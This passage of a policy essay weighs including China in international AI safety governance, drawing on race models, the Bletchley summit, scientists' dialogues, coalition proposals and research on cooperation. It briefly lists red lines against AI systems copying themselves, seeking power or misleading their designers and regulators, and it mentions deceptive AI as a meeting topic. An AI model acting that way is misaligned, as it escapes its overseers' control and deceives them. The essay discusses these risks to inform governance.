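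Suppose first that the reward for racing while the rival is careful is 3. A country that believes its rival will be careful with probability *p* then expects 4*p* from being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Being careful is better when *p* is above 2/3. If *p* is 1/2, a country expects 2 from being careful and 2.5 from racing, so two countries that would both prefer mutual care will race because neither trusts the other enough. If a credible declaration raised *p* to 0.7, each would expect 2.8 from being careful and 2.7 from racing, and both could slow down without inspectors or penalties.

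Now suppose that being fast against a careful rival yields 5 instead of 4, because the winner expects a lasting military or commercial lead. If the rival is fast, being careful yields 0 and being fast yields 2. Each country then does better by being fast whatever its rival does, and neither trust nor promises alone can change that. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

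The result changes if a country can catch its rival cheating. Suppose it detects cheating with probability *q*, and a detected cheater gets only 2 because the rival responds in time. Being fast against a careful rival then yields 2*q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 3*q*. Being careful yields 4, so it is better when *q* is above 1/3.

That threshold applies only if the rival is certain to be careful. When there is doubt, a country will be careful only if *p* is above 2/(1 + 3*q*). If countries catch two cheats in three, for example, *p* must again be above 2/3, as it was when the reward for speed was only 3. Even with perfect detection, a country would need to believe that its rival was more likely than not to be careful. Verification, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, therefore reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it.

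A declaration has another weakness, even in the version where the reward is 3. A country that secretly plans to be fast still gains if its rival is careful, because it gets 3 instead of 2. It therefore has a reason to promise care whatever it intends, so its rival should discount the promise. To be credible, a declaration needs steps that a country planning to cheat would want to avoid, such as publishing test results or admitting foreign auditors, neither of which the Bletchley Declaration requires.

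The case for including China depends on how large the reward for racing ahead is, and the numbers cannot establish this for the United States and China. If the reward is modest, getting China to endorse a statement may be useful in itself, but if it is large, the statement is useful only as a step towards an agreement that both sides can check.

### What research on AI races adds

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues published an influential model of the problem, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster. More safety means slower development, and the fastest competitor wins. Each competitor therefore gains by giving up some safety, which pushes its rivals to do the same.

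The 2016 model also includes enmity (*e*), which is how much a competitor minds losing to a rival that avoids disaster. The winner of a safe race gets 1, a loser gets 1 − *e*, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. With two equally matched competitors and an expected level of safety *S*, each has an expected payoff of *S*(1 − *e*/2). If *e* is 1, a competitor considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster and will accept great danger to prevent that victory. Competitors don't care who wins if *e* is 0, so they have no reason to cut safety. If better relations between Washington and Beijing lowered *e*, they could therefore make a race safer even without an agreement on AI.

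Later work treats the race as a series of steps. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that follows safety procedures uses extra resources and moves more slowly than one that ignores them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a related model in which competitors share the benefits of the AI market in proportion to their speed. A team that moves one and a half times as fast as a careful rival would take 60% of the benefits, but if both teams ignore safety, neither gets ahead.

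*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a similar race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned more immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, but the follow-up study *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) explains that this player also risked losing out, depending on how often it had chosen unsafely.

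In the experiment, players behaved less safely when they fell behind. Governments may not behave like players in a laboratory game, but if they do, a country that believes it is losing will be the hardest to persuade to be careful. For now, that country is more likely to be China. American export controls, which are meant to keep China behind, could then make a safety agreement harder to reach.

### What the models leave out

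In *To regulate or not* and the 2026 experiment, the danger of unsafe development falls on whoever takes the risk. Supporters of including China instead assume, as Armstrong's model does, that a disaster in one country would also hurt the others. A government that came to believe this would value an unsafe lead less. Its reward for racing ahead might fall from 5 to 3, and a declaration that had been useless could begin to work. This is the best argument for giving China a part in joint scientific reports, such as the one that the Bletchley governments commissioned from Bengio, because evidence can change what a government wants as well as what it expects of its rival.

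The table also shows a single choice, whereas governments and companies choose again with every new model. Repetition can support cooperation even when the reward for cheating is 5. Suppose each country stays careful until the other cheats, and is fast from then on. Cheating gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round, so staying careful is worthwhile if each country values the next round more than a third as much as the present one. But this works only if each country can see what the other did in the last round and there is another round to come. A government that expects the first country with superhuman AI to win permanently has little reason to worry about later rounds.

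Finally, companies, rather than countries, develop most frontier models. A government may sincerely promise care but fail to ensure it because it cannot monitor what happens inside its own country's laboratories. There are also more than two developers, they are unequal, and each additional one is another that the rest must trust. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not determine what a third country does, but persuading that country to be careful would be hard if those two were racing.

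### Contact and misreading

In the version of the game where trust matters, two countries can race because each underestimates how careful the other is willing to be. Regular contact could correct that mistake. It could also help officials notice when they use the same term to mean different things, as they do with "AI safety".

The longest-running example of such contact is among scientists, in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began near Oxford in October 2023. Its founders were Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. CHAI published the first statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. Four of the 19 signatories, including Yi Zeng, worked at Chinese institutions. Zeng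 chaired a roundtable at Bletchley the next day.

The first IDAIS statement is much more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories wanted governments to register all models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of frontier developers. They also wanted red lines, meaning things that no AI system may do, and wanted any system that crosses one to be shut down immediately. They asked leading companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

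The group proposed five red lines in Beijing in March 2024. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, give substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. It also should not consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things. The signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, and the head of research at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, according to the organisers' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

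Later that year in Venice, the scientists asked states to cooperate on safety and treat it as "distinct from broader geostrategic competition" over AI capabilities. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they also called for research on verification, including audits and mechanisms built into AI chips, so that states could eventually check each other's claims. A meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive their developers, and the London meeting in April 2026 dealt with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

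These statements show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on concrete rules, so differences of language or culture cannot explain why their governments have not. But they do not show that the governments would accept the same rules, because the signatories spoke only for themselves. Even a chief executive does not commit his company by signing. The organisers say that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, but this may have been politeness.

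Supporters of the dialogues often compare them with Cold War talks on nuclear weapons. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels recalls the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet about these weapons, and the conferences that followed. The comparison is encouraging, but the Soviet and American governments could count missiles and detect nuclear explosions from a distance, while nobody can yet inspect an AI model by satellite.

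There is better evidence that contact changed the debate within China. In *Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts created as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. They write that taking part in international forums such as Bletchley helped to make AI safety, at least potentially, a legitimate policy priority in China. Chinese scientists had already worried about the subject since the late 2010s, and Bletchley gave them more standing at home, which exclusion would have prevented.

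Contact can also make a race worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the danger rose as competitors learned more about one another's capabilities, because a competitor that knows it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. Talks about how to test an AI model are therefore safer than talks that reveal how capable it is, although the two are hard to separate in practice.

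### Rival institutions

Supporters of inclusion also warn that a country shut out of one body will build another. The world could then have two sets of standards and nowhere to settle disputes between them. Tanner and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, wrote in August 2026 that China had "ambitions to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance", citing WAICO, founded a month earlier.

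WAICO fits the warning imperfectly, because Britain invited China to Bletchley and China still built its own organisation. Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the summit, after his government had received the invitation. Supporters of inclusion can answer that China never received the full participation that might have satisfied it, since it was admitted to the general statement but not to the testing plan, and had no seat in the G7. That may be right, but China also had reasons to want an organisation it could host and lead, and an invitation to another country's summit would not have removed them.

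Inclusion could still affect what the rival body does. If Chinese officials also work in forums with Western governments, they have a reason to keep the standards compatible. The United Nations already runs one such forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all 193 member states. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, and the UN plans a second meeting in New York in May 2027. But a forum that includes everyone may spend much of its time on subjects other than catastrophic risk. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group that put help with capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues.

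### Attendance and agreement

In his closing speech on 2 November, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) recalled that some people had said Britain should not invite China, and others that it could never reach an agreement with China. "Both were wrong," he said. He did not take seriously enough the obvious objection to the Bletchley invitation, which is that a country can attend a meeting, and even endorse its conclusions, without changing anything it does.

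By signing the Bletchley Declaration, China disproved the claim that it would never agree to anything. Liz Truss had objected that China would not keep its word, and on 2 November it was too early to tell whether she was right. Rishi Sunak's government had also made its most practical arrangement, the testing plan, without China.

Outside observers were also impressed that an agreement existed at all. Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre called the Bletchley Declaration "very significant" in Sim's report for Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*. According to Sim, it was the first international agreement that China and the United States had both signed since one on Arctic fishing in 2018. That count must leave out bilateral deals, since the two countries signed a trade agreement in January 2020. The fishing agreement is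 also a treaty, unlike the declaration.

Gill (2023) was more measured in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government in London. He thought the summit had achieved its narrow aims, with results near the upper end of what anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. He credited Sunak with withstanding the controversy over China and starting a conversation among governments about risks and rules. But he thought Britain had little chance of leading a regime that included both the United States and China, and he considered technical and commercial forces more important than diplomacy.

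Sunak's earlier speech contains a better answer to the objection. When he spoke of "at least trying" to engage the leading AI powers, he admitted that the attempt might fail. On this view, Britain could justify the invitation without predicting that China would keep its promises. Britain risked some embarrassment and a quarrel within the governing party, but it gained a chance of cooperation that it could not have had otherwise. It also kept its own safety institute and its testing agreement with allies, whatever China did. The argument holds only while the risks of trying stay low. It does not justify giving China sensitive research, or weakening domestic protections, in the hope that China will reciprocate.

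## The case against including China

Supporters of exclusion think allied or democratic states should agree on AI rules without China. Some would exclude it permanently, while others want it to accept the rules eventually but not help write them. In Britain, the argument began as a dispute within the governing Conservative Party in the week before the Bletchley summit. American officials and AI executives have since made broader versions of it, some of which have little to do with China.

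### The Conservative critics

Liz Truss published her letter to Rishi Sunak on 26 October 2023, a few hours after he defended the invitation at the Royal Society. She was "deeply disturbed" that Britain would welcome a state that had "used and abused technology to aid its oppression of millions", according to City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*. She wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security", and that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, given its "cavalier attitude to international law". She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead.

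Truss also cited the 2020 decision by Oliver Dowden, then digital secretary, to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. She thought the same concerns should have governed the guest list. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Huawei's equipment would have carried British communications for years, whereas a vice-minister at a conference only attends and speaks. The Huawei decision concerned infrastructure, so it is a good precedent for keeping Chinese AI out of power stations, but not for keeping Chinese officials out of a conference.

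Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said that the government's stance on China "smells of appeasement" and that engagement "only makes us look weak", as Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*. In British politics "appeasement" recalls the concessions to Hitler in the 1930s, so the charge implies that Britain conceded something to China. Britain gave China no technology and made it no special promises, so the concession, if there was one, was the recognition that comes with an invitation.

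Not every Conservative critic of China agreed with them. Bob Seely, an MP who had pushed for a tougher policy towards Beijing, told Forrest and Devlin that the invitation was "broadly good news", because it was too early to shut China out of the conversation. But he also saw a risk that China would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing".

### Broken promises

Some evidence supports Truss's charge about international law. In a 1984 treaty, China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its freedoms and a high degree of autonomy for 50 years after the 1997 handover. Britain has maintained since 2021 that China is in continuing breach of that treaty. China also rejected a 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, although it had joined the convention under which the tribunal sat. A critic can argue that if China disregards treaties, it is unlikely to feel bound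 by a declaration.

Both cases concerned territory, where Beijing is least likely to compromise, so they may be a poor guide to how it would act on AI-assisted terrorism. China's record since 2023 on its AI commitments is better evidence.

The best reply is that excluding an unreliable country leaves the others with no promise from it, and that distrust is a reason to insist on verification. American presidents signed arms treaties with Soviet leaders they did not trust, and relied on satellites and inspectors to catch violations.

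This reply fails when one side gives something up before it can check on the other. If the United States delayed a model for six months because China had promised to do the same, and China broke its promise, the United States could lose six months of its lead. Nobody at Bletchley agreed to a concession like this, so Truss's argument was weak against the summit she was writing about, but it would be strong against a pause that nobody could verify.

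### Surveillance and the meaning of safety

Critics also doubt that China wants the same thing as the other signatories. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, raised this concern in its May 2026 policy paper *2028*. The paper's main example is Xinjiang, the region in western China where security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring to control ethnic minorities. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments used to need many people to carry out surveillance and repression, which limited what they could do, and that powerful AI might remove this limit.

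A government that regards dissent as a danger can endorse "AI safety" and then censor in its name. This worry is plausible because Chinese officials already use the term for political content. But it counts against a shared declaration only if the declaration helps the government censor. Good evidence of this would include a Chinese regulator citing the Bletchley Declaration to defend a censorship rule, or Chinese delegates writing surveillance features into an international technical standard.

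America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy of July 2025, accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Such suspicion is more warranted for standards than for summit declarations, because manufacturers design products to meet standards.

The best reply is that drafters can avoid terms like "harmful content", which China and Britain interpret differently. They can instead write commitments that mean much the same in both countries, such as not helping anyone engineer a pandemic.

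The division between democracies and autocracies is also less clear than Truss suggested. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in a June 2026 essay that American law lets the government buy people's data from private companies and use it for mass surveillance. He wanted Congress to close that gap and ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. American citizens can argue for such limits in court and at elections, which is an important difference, but a coalition of democracies would need rules for its own members too.

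### Standing and information

Duncan Smith objected to the standing that inclusion would give China. Taking part in an international summit makes a government look like a responsible partner, and the government can use that image at home and in countries it hopes to win over. Seely thought China and the West would compete mainly for countries aligned with neither, such as India and those of the Middle East and South America.

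Any standing that China gained from Bletchley is hard to measure. If Bletchley had made other governments more willing to follow China, they might have mentioned it when they joined WAICO, but they spoke of technology and representation instead. Some of the standing also went to Chinese scientists who worry about AI safety, whom Western governments should want to help.

A more concrete worry is that information shared with Chinese researchers will reach the Chinese state. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the White House under President Biden and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, assumes that the Chinese military and intelligence services will use any commercial technology that is useful to them. In the ChinaTalk interview *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said that large Chinese cloud companies already serve the security agencies and will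 presumably sell them AI as well. He added that Chinese technology companies stopped openly resisting the state when Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view. If Chhabra's assumption is right, the state can also use anything Chinese researchers learn from Western colleagues about how a model fails.

The risk of exposing secrets by including China depends on what the participants discuss. Ministers at a plenary session reveal almost nothing, and Britain had kept China out of the testing plan, where the sensitive details would be. Exclusion also does not protect the secrets that matter most commercially. In September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, said that Chinese developers had made "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from Claude and GPT, as KPBS reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).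 This technique, called distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another, so it requires access to the model but not attendance at a summit. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

### Weaker texts

When every participant must agree to a text, it can be only as strict as the most reluctant one will accept. Suppose possible rules were scored from 0, for no rules, to 10, for compulsory licences and inspections, and that Britain would accept anything up to 7, the EU up to 8, the United States up to 5 and China up to 3. A text that needed the agreement of all four could not go beyond 3, but without China it could reach 5.

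These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument holds only if China is the most reluctant participant. If the United States would accept only 2, leaving China out would gain nothing.

To show that including China weakens agreements, one would need to compare agreements on the same subject with and without China and find that those without it were consistently stronger. The Bletchley testing plan is consistent with this, since it went further than the Declaration China signed, but many other countries were also missing from the plan. The plan also supports the best reply to the argument, because governments that wanted more than the Declaration agreed to more among themselves the next day. A weak text with China prevents a stronger one without it only if governments settle for the weak one.

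### Objections to rules of any kind

By February 2025 the United States was itself one of the reluctant countries. Vice President J. D. Vance opened his speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) shows that most of his early complaints were about Europe. He said excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". He criticised the EU's rules on online content and the cost of its privacy law to small firms, and said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening controls on its technology companies. In the Associated Press, Adamson and Madhani (2025) called the speech a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

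In a separate passage on authoritarian governments, Vance said that "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, according to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He said that some regimes had also stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces, and that the administration would block such efforts "full stop". NBC Connecticut noted that he also attacked cheap, heavily subsidised technology without mentioning the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose low-cost model had just alarmed American investors.

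The two objections differ in whether the speaker would accept the same rule if China had no part in it. Truss did not object to an AI agreement among allies. Vance's objection to European privacy law did not depend on China, and a government that dislikes binding safety rules cannot blame China for their absence. Vance did not reject every international arrangement, however. He said that America wanted partners and a regime that encourages AI "rather than strangles it".

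The AI Action Plan combines the two objections under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It first complains that bodies such as the UN and the G7 have promoted burdensome regulations, and vague codes of conduct with cultural agendas that conflict with American values. It then raises the Chinese companies and their surveillance standards. The first two complaints would apply even to bodies that exclude China, such as the G7.

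The plan calls for the United States to oppose China inside these bodies, not to expel China or leave them. The law firm Steptoe, in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, reads it as a call for strong American participation, because China might otherwise fill the gap. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, welcomed the aim of opposing China there in *Reading between the lines*, but observed that the plan treats partners mostly as potential customers or obstacles.

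The plan does propose one group without China. According to MeriTalk, it recommends an "AI global alliance" to keep adversaries from obtaining technology under US export controls. Members of such an alliance could deny China all advanced chips without agreeing on how to test AI models.

### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's proposal is more ambitious because it combines denying adversaries chips with common safety rules. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called the strategy an "entente". Democracies would secure the supply of chips, cut adversaries off from it and gain a clear lead in AI. They would then share the benefits with a growing group of countries, until their rivals were better off accepting the same terms than competing.

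Amodei gave more detail in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members of the coalition would trade chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and withhold them from adversaries. They would coordinate their policies on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, so that companies faced compatible standards, and defend one another against hostile AI. Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit others that met its standards. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join," he wrote.

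Allies that agree on a common position before negotiating with China have more bargaining power. Only a few countries, among them Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. If each negotiated alone, China could buy from whichever asked for the least in return, and the others would have nothing left to trade. A common position prevents that. The best evidence for this strategy would be cases where allies together won a concession from Beijing that separate talks had not.

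The drawback is that allies who have spent a year settling a text among themselves will be reluctant to reopen it. China could then only accept or refuse the terms, which is what its officials object to when they demand an equal voice. Jordan Ryan argues more broadly in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Toda Peace Institute, 2026) that people are more likely to follow rules they have helped to shape, and that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits.

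Amodei's position in September 2026 was harder to classify, because he supported excluding China for now and cooperating with it later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he called for the AI industry to slow down, and warned that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger". He wanted Washington to keep withholding chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. But he also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to KPBS, so his plan depends on moving from exclusion to cooperation.

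### The leverage it assumes

For the coalition to bargain successfully, China must need the coalition's chips, be unable to get them another way, and be unable to retaliate just as painfully. Anthropic's evidence on the first condition is fairly strong. It cites an analysis of company plans that puts Huawei's total computing output at 4% of the American chip designer Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra told a Senate committee in December 2025 that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most important controllable factor in the AI gap. This matches what several Chinese executives have said about their shortage of computing power.

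The second condition does not currently hold, as Anthropic admits. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This is legal because US export law covers chip sales but not remote use. Stopping it would require the cooperation of governments that the Trump administration antagonised with tariffs in 2025, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

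China can also retaliate. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in missiles and drones, and in 2025 it agreed to keep exporting them in return for lower American tariffs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Washington "has to tread carefully" and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. Both governments also seem less certain of the value of chips than the argument requires. Trump has been willing to sell China Nvidia's H200, a powerful though not leading chip, and Beijing has avoided buying it to develop its own chip industry.

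Even with better enforcement, a threat works as leverage only if the other side can escape it by agreeing. If the coalition will deny chips to China whatever China does, Beijing gains nothing by signing. Amodei would let China join, but his conditions include giving up AI-powered repression, and the Communist Party would probably see that as a demand to weaken its own hold on power. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposes a less demanding deal that would not require China to change its political system. He expects China to refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so he wants Washington to use the threat of throttling to get a slowdown that binds both countries.

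The coalition would also need to attract everyone else. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) points out that China's open models appeal to governments that want control over important technology. An American contract on strict terms has to compete with those models.

### How large a lead it needs

Anthropic wants democracies to lead China in AI by 12 to 24 months in 2028. In May 2026 it estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. KPBS reported in September that some Chinese models were just as capable by some measures. So democracies do not yet have the lead that this strategy depends on.

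The difference matters because supporters want the lead to give developers time to make their systems safe and governments the strength to bargain. If the coalition slows down for six months of extra safety work while China does not, a six-month lead disappears. An 18-month lead shrinks to 12 months, which might be enough for bargaining. The coalition can't use the same months for both purposes, and if it keeps the whole lead for bargaining, it gains no extra safety.

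Supporters sometimes describe the lead in military terms. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. Both comparisons depend on AI compressing decades of military progress into a few years. Neither is a reason to expect such dominance from a lead of several months, and Iraq, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons.

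If the comparisons are right, they create another problem, because a government that expects its rival to become unbeatable has strong reason to race, steal or even attack before that happens. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay critical of Amodei, describes this as a security dilemma, in which each side takes the other's defensive steps for aggression. Beijing's response to Amodei's September essay gives the criticism some support, since the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Yet less than two weeks later China agreed to an AI dialogue with the United States, so talk of containment had not made cooperation impossible.

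The physicist Max Tegmark raises a more basic objection in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He argues that the strategy is against American security interests, whatever one thinks of China, because nobody yet knows how to control the systems the coalition would be racing to build, so a lead in building them would protect no one. Amodei can answer that a larger lead leaves more time to solve that problem, but this is true only if the leading companies stop racing one another long enough to use that time.

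### If China does not join

Amodei accepts that China may stay out. If it does, he thinks the coalition would leave democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. This approach addresses military rivalry much better than it addresses accidents and terrorism, which, as Ryan points out, would not stop at the coalition's borders. The coalition could strengthen its own defences and test its own models, but it would have no inspectors in Chinese laboratories.

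Ryan contrasts the proposal with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. He concedes that verification is difficult, and notes that talks on inspections for the treaty banning biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after years of work. He sees this difficulty as a reason to start designing AI inspections early.

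The nuclear history supports Amodei more than Ryan acknowledges. The Soviet Union helped to write the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, joined only in 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. The treaty was useful in the meantime, and China eventually accepted rules that it had not written. But American officials concluded that China had helped Pakistan to develop nuclear weapons before it joined. Waiting for a powerful country to join can work, but other countries are at risk until it does. Supporters of the coalition expect transformative AI by about 2028, so they do not think they can wait that long for China.

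*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, argues that the United States should extend its lead over China to gain time and bargaining strength, while developing verification technology and preparing for diplomacy now. This version of the coalition argument is easier to defend than a plan that postpones all contact until the lead is secure, because the coalition could offer a verifiable agreement once China was ready to bargain. It also requires some early work with Chinese experts, since Beijing is unlikely to trust inspection tools that only its rivals have examined.

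## The case for limited engagement

Supporters of limited engagement want to start working with Chinese experts now on subjects where cooperation makes both sides safer, while withholding whatever would strengthen a rival. They agree with supporters of inclusion that an AI disaster in one country could hurt the other, and with supporters of exclusion that the Chinese state will use what its researchers learn. Their position depends on being able to tell in advance which subjects are safe to share.

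*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had such locks too, and the early ones were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. It is harder to share AI safety techniques without revealing anything sensitive, because the technique that makes a model safer is often part of the model.

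### What rivals can safely work on together

Universities and companies already screen their foreign partners by checking names against sanctions lists, looking for military links and finding out whether US export rules cover the item. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these checks consider the particular technology, so a researcher can clear a partner without learning what the project might reveal. They suggest checking for four more risks.

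Joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. It might help a rival more than it helps the leading country. It might expose secrets outside AI. For instance, researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate the damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do. It might also let a partner do harm directly, such as by hiding a back door in shared software.

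The authors then rated four areas of research in which governments or scientists had begun to cooperate or had proposed to.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
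| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of it. They do best because the drafters mostly write down what they all already know. The authors worry mainly about politics, because governments and companies have used technical standards to favour their own industries. China has used a world trade rule to make foreign companies follow standards that suit Chinese ones, but the authors consider such misuse by China the exception.

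Research on verification also suits limited cooperation, because a method for checking how much computing power a company used to train a model does not improve the model. However, inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and security systems, and a partner who helped design the checking tool could build in a way to fake compliance. One proposal would reduce that danger by developing the tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws.

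Evaluations, which test what a model can do, are riskier because the most important ones draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. Shared infrastructure ranges from a joint computing cluster, which a partner could use for almost any purpose, to harmless tools such as Inspect, the British institute's free testing software.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification are the easier areas for rivals to cooperate in, though they do not tell governments to avoid the other two. None of the 22 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, lists a Chinese institution. They rated only the risks, using judgment rather than measurement, and left the benefits to later research. A subject can look safe because neither side gains much from it, which may be true of protocols that only record common knowledge.

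American and Chinese scientists already collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to figures that Bucknall and colleagues cite from Stanford University's AI Index. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American authors and was still ahead when the data ended, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The safety figures count a paper once for every foreign country involved. They leave out 2023 and 2024, for which the data were incomplete, so they cannot show how well this cooperation has survived since Bletchley. They do show that a policy of no contact would have to end existing work as well as prevent new work.

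### Where the two countries already agree

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for subjects on which the two countries already agree. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both papers, so they are not fully independent. In April 2024 his team collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents. These included regulations, technical standards, two Chinese scholars' drafts of an AI law, company white papers, and the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with their models.

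The comparison leaves out international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own public. This makes it a useful check on the Bletchley Declaration.

Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents in the original and marked 430 passages, 241 of them Chinese. They labelled each passage by the kind of risk or approach to governing AI it described, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database. Two authors then independently graded the overlap on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion. They called it strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the material reflected different understandings.

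| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
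| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Agreement is strong on matters that hardly any government would oppose, such as reliable products and consultation. The areas of moderate agreement matter more because they include dangerous capabilities, but the details there are less encouraging than "moderate" suggests. A Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 version of its safety requirements, then removed the reference from a later draft. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, tested models on hazardous chemicals but classed them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography.

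American officials instead wanted to know whether a model helps someone build a weapon more than an internet search would. A model that refuses to discuss poisons could pass the Chinese test but still fail the American one if it helps with laboratory steps that sound innocent.

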